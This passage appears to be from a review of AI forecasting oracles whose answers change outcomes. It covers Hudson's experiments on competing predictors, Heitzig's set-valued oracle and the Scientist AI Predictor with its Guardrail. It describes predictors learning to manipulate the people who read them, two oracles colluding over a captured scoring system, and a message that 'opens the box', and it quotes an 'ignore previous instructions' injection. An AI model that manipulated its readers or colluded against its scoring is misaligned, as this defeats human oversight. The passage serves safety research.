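Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random parameters set the true probabilities, and a simulated person with random preferences tended to take whichever action looked best. Ordinary training ignores a forecast's effect on the reader's decision, but Hudson included that effect so that training would reward manipulation.

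A predictor trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the person took, but its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the person's results stopped improving. When its forecast for an action was poor, training pushed it to stop the person from choosing that action, so the forecast stayed poor. Predictors trained in competition became more accurate across all the actions, and the person's results kept improving.

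In one version of the method, the competitor was a copy of the same network that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off different parts of the network to get two slightly different competing forecasts.

A second experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared both kinds of competition with training that left out the reader's reaction, which resembles learning from historical records. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed more of the manipulation than training without the reaction did, and removed it faster. Its advantage over competition between identical copies was not statistically significant. The results changed little with a different scoring rule or with more than two predictors.

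These experiments show that competition can cancel an incentive the researcher deliberately put into training. They don't show how a large model would behave if it could plan, or if it had picked up the incentive in some other way.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and they cover only equilibria. Two copies of one model will at least have the same information, but they will probably also make the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that extra care is useless, they tie at zero, the hospital never provides the care, and there is no outcome to show that they were wrong. The proofs also assume that the scores add up to zero. A hostile AI that had taken over the scoring system could give both predictors the maximum score, as in Armstrong's story of two counterfactual oracles that help each other.

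### An oracle that reports a range

Heitzig keeps a single oracle but lets it answer with a set of probabilities. If the oracle announced either 0.1 or 0.9, the founder's chance of success would become that number. Reporting a set lets the oracle avoid choosing between them, as long as a rule determines which set it reports.

An obvious rule requires the set to contain the chance of success after the founder reads it. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy this rule but do not overlap, so the oracle would have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 1 always satisfies it too, but gives her no information. The rule also ignores how she might use the answer. If she hears "0.1 to 0.9", she may act as if the chance were 0.9, and the oracle has given her no reason not to.

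Heitzig therefore uses a stricter rule. Let f(C) be the chance of the event if people hear the answer C. The set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side contains every probability that can result when a reader narrows C down to a subset C′ and acts on it. The equation means that C contains all of these probabilities and no others. C′ can be the empty set, which represents the oracle giving no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the baseline f(∅), the probability of the event in that case.

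Several sets may satisfy this equation, but one of them always lies inside all the others. Heitzig proves this with the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to any procedure whose output never shrinks when its input grows. Collecting reactions is such a procedure, because a set keeps all its parts when it grows. The oracle reports the smallest set, called the least fixed point. This rule depends only on which sets contain which, so it favours neither high nor low probabilities.

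To find this set, the oracle starts with an empty set and adds only what it must. In the petrol example, the baseline is 20%, and the chance of a shortage becomes 0.1 + 0.6p if drivers read a forecast of p. Suppose drivers who see several numbers react to the highest.

| Step | Forecasts in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 20%, 22% |
| 3 | 20%, 22%, 23.2% |
| 4 | 20%, 22%, 23.2%, 23.92% |
| Limit | All of these, the ones that follow, and 25% |

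No step reaches 25%, but drivers who saw the whole infinite list would react to its upper limit, making the chance of a shortage 25%. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain any number that its members approach.

An endless list is impractical to publish, so he also considers answers restricted to intervals. He proves that, under three conditions, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated revision would reach. The chance of the event must change continuously with the forecast, and it must not fall when the forecast rises. Announcing a range also must not lead to a result outside those that the single numbers in the range would produce.

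The petrol example meets these conditions, so the oracle reports 20% to 25%. If it rounds outwards to whole percentages at each step, the interval grows from 20% to 20–22%, then 20–24%, then 20–25%, where it stops. The lower end is the forecast a counterfactual oracle would give, and the upper end is the forecast that would still be correct after drivers reacted to it.

### How useful the range is

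The range depends heavily on the baseline. In the bank-run example, suppose a higher forecast always makes a run more likely. If the chance of a run is 55% when nobody reads a forecast, the oracle reports 10% to 55%. If it is 65%, the oracle reports 65% to 90%. Two banks in almost the same condition get very different answers. Heitzig defends this by arguing that someone who starts at 55% and keeps revising will never reach 90%. He also offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which would give both banks 10% to 90%.

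He calculated both versions for the founder, using a baseline of 40%. The smallest set covered 10% to about 26%, plus a few isolated points up to 40%, so it left out 80% and 90%. The isolated points appeared because he had assumed that a vague answer unsettles the founder, which breaks one of the conditions for intervals. The wider version ran from 10% to 90%, and hearing that whole range would leave her with about a 41% chance of success, almost the same as her baseline.

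The dam example breaks a different condition, because a higher forecast leads to more repairs and so to a lower chance of failure. A smallest interval still exists. The chance of failure is 80% with no forecast and 32% after a forecast of 80%. If engineers who read a range react as they would to some number within it, every number from 32% to 80% leads to a chance of failure between 32% and 61%, so the interval stops growing at 32–80%. The engineers would learn little from so wide a range, although its upper end is the figure they need to justify repairs.

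To calculate any of these sets, the oracle must estimate how people would react to answers that nobody has published. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the chance of the event after each possible answer, and using a separate search to find the set. Training would score only the accuracy of the network's predictions, not the set that the search found. But outcomes can correct the network only for answers that people read, which he lists as an open problem. If the network overestimated the reaction to some unpublished forecast, the range could become too wide, and no later outcome would directly expose the error.

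The paper contains proofs and a numerical example, but no test with a trained network or real readers. The interval result requires that people given a range react within it, and experiments are needed to test whether they do. Heitzig discloses that he produced the text with the help of an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, and takes full responsibility for the content. The proofs are in the paper or its appendix, so mathematicians can check them.

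### The Scientist AI Predictor

Researchers working with Yoshua Bengio proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" in 2025. Their July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describes the system's central component, the Predictor, and argues mathematically that it would be safe.

The group had earlier favoured counterfactual questions, which assume that the answer has no effect. Heitzig attributes the suggestion to ask only such questions to Bengio and colleagues (2024) and Fornasiere and colleagues (2026), and objects that these questions describe the wrong world. The July 2026 design also requires its Predictor to forecast what would happen if people read a particular answer.

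The design starts by changing the training data. A language model learns from text as it stands, whether the text is a measurement or a rumour. The Predictor's data record only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. They record everything else as a claim, with its source and date. If a newspaper prints "petrol will run out by Friday", the data record only that the newspaper claimed this on a certain day.

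The Predictor has to assign a probability to petrol running out. During training, a helper system called the Explainer suggests facts that might explain each record. If the record is a claim, these must include the possibility that the claim is true. A coming shortage would help to explain the newspaper's report, the queues at petrol stations and a refinery's announcement all at once. The paper assumes, on informal grounds, that such facts will usually explain the data better than a model of what people tend to say.

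This separation addresses a weakness of language models, which is that they continue a text as its likely author would. A person who wants to know whether a proposed solution works could ask the Predictor for the probability that it does, instead of asking for text that sounds like a solution. The separation might also partly protect against hostile instructions hidden in web pages, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. The paper sets out what a program that converts the text must achieve, but doesn't provide one.

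The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after starting with a broad range of possible explanations and updating on every record. The paper calls a Predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

### Training that ignores what answers do

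Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means the effects of a Predictor's published answers never influence how it learns or whether its developers keep it. This rules out training on readers' ratings. It also rules out comparing several versions after release and keeping the one with the best record, as the company in the petrol example does when it copies its most accurate oracle each year.

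Each Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. The outcomes that follow its answers may become ordinary records for training a later Predictor. A counterfactual oracle instead learns from the outcomes of its own questions, so people have to hide some of its answers.

The paper also states the requirement mathematically and illustrates it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so a Predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

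Up and down are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them symmetrically. If it forecasts 75% when the number is −5, it must forecast 25% when the number is 5. Driving the number to 10 would need a forecast of 75% at both −5 and 5, so the rule forbids it. But the rule allows a Predictor to drive the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap. It requires symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make asymmetric errors, and says the requirement is hard to check from a system's behavior.

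### Code that chooses what to publish

The Predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, a change that people make to the world from outside. If a trusted forecaster announces a 90% chance of a petrol shortage, officials may infer that supplies are already low. If they instead imagine typing 90% into the forecasting website themselves, they learn nothing about supplies and can think only about how drivers would react. The Predictor must answer questions about the typed number. It would give a 20% chance of a shortage if the website shows nothing, 22% if it shows 20%, and 25% if it shows 25%. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

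Code outside the Predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses which number to show. It looks for a number that will still be the Predictor's forecast after publication, which is 25% in this case. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it can favor the number with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which would be 10% in the bank-run example. If no number qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest. The published forecast may still determine what happens to the bank, but the people who wrote the criteria are responsible for the choice.

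Before publishing an answer, the system uses the Predictor as a Guardrail. The Guardrail compares the chance of a specified harm if people see the answer with the chance if they don't, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of the harm. If the harm is a petrol shortage, publishing a forecast of 25% raises its chance from 20% to 25%, which adds 0.29 to the log-odds. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million would add 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the Guardrail would allow the petrol forecast and withhold the other answer.

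The Guardrail treats silence as the safe option, which is a poor assumption when people need a warning. *Safety from Honesty* notes that such cases need separate analysis.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using its answers, even with the Guardrail, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit that people have set. The theorem states that

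chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose untrained Predictors, whose parameters are random, are grouped by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor from training is at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that C is finite, and the rest of the proof is a few lines of algebra. The result is reassuring only if C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either. The argument for a small C is that training receives no signal about the effects of answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. They could become common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that training does reward.

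The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a Guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't rely on independence. Independence is a weak assumption, though, because a network with one mistaken belief, such as that gently worded messages are harmless, could make thousands of these errors together. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the training error. People also can't measure R by testing random networks, because these almost never have the low training error of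 a useful Predictor. The paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors at each level of error. Finding many would disprove a small R, but R could still be large if the search found none.

The ideal target must also be safe. Even if the Guardrail judges each answer correctly, many small increases in risk could add up. If 100 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of a catastrophe and the increases accumulated, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. The paper must therefore also assume that the whole series of answers stays within the limit.

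The argument concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, so it offers little protection against the worst case in Armstrong's model, in which one message opens the box. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, a rigged starting point or dataset, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it cover agents built on top of the Predictor or interactions between several Predictors, so the petrol companies whose oracles learned from each other's forecasts would still need another solution.

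A capable system might also know things that it doesn't report. The paper partly addresses this by requiring the Explainer to state its reasoning in claims that the Predictor evaluates and that affect the final forecast. Knowledge that can't be put into words would remain hidden. *Safety from Honesty* contains no experiments, and the researchers don't plan to start from an existing language model, so testing the full design would require training a new system. They suggest that adapting an existing model could provide some earlier evidence.

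Heitzig presents his work as a complement to this design, but he criticises the Scaffold's criteria for still leaving the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts to human judgement. His smallest set would remove that choice. He admits that the two designs don't fit together perfectly, because the Scaffold publishes one number and his oracle reports a range. He also proposes that the Guardrail use a range of estimates for the chance of harm. It could then publish an answer, withhold it or defer the decision, based on the highest estimate in the range.

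### Comparing the new designs with erasure

The designs differ in where they put the choice of answer and in what people have to trust.

| Design | Who reads the answer | What the score measures | Who chooses among possible answers | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | People, except after an erasure | Accuracy when nobody has read the answer | Nobody, since only one forecast is best | The random draw, the judge and the box |
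| Joint scoring | The person deciding what to do | Accuracy compared with rival predictors | The person deciding | The predictors' shared knowledge and the list of actions |
| Set-valued oracle | Everyone | Accuracy about reactions to each possible answer | A fixed mathematical rule | Estimates of reactions to unpublished answers |
| Scientist AI | People, unless the Guardrail withholds the answer | Fit to a fixed collection of records | Outside code with audited criteria | The data, the code and the rarity of dangerous Predictors |

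They would also answer the same questions differently. The next table assumes that the chance of a bank run is 40% if nobody reads a forecast, that each design works as intended, and that the Scaffold prefers the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

| Design | Petrol shortage | Bank run | Dam failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Joint scoring | 20% if officials publish nothing, 25% if they publish 25% | 40% if the newspaper prints nothing, 10% if it prints 10% | 80% without extra repairs, and a separate forecast for each repair plan |
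| Set-valued oracle | 20–25% | 10–40% | 32–80% |
| Scientist AI | 25% | 10% | 50% |

The Scientist AI system gives the best result for the bank, because publishing 10% calms depositors and proves accurate. It does worse for the dam, where the self-fulfilling forecast of 50% prompts fewer repairs than the counterfactual oracle's 80%. The Guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, since publishing 50% is safer than publishing nothing. The engineers could avoid the problem by asking the Predictor for the chance of failure if they get no forecast, which is what the counterfactual oracle predicts.

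Every design in the table except the counterfactual oracle needs evidence about what people do after reading an answer. Old records contain little such evidence, especially for forecasts as extreme as 90%. *Safety from Honesty* suggests creating small, harmless situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data.
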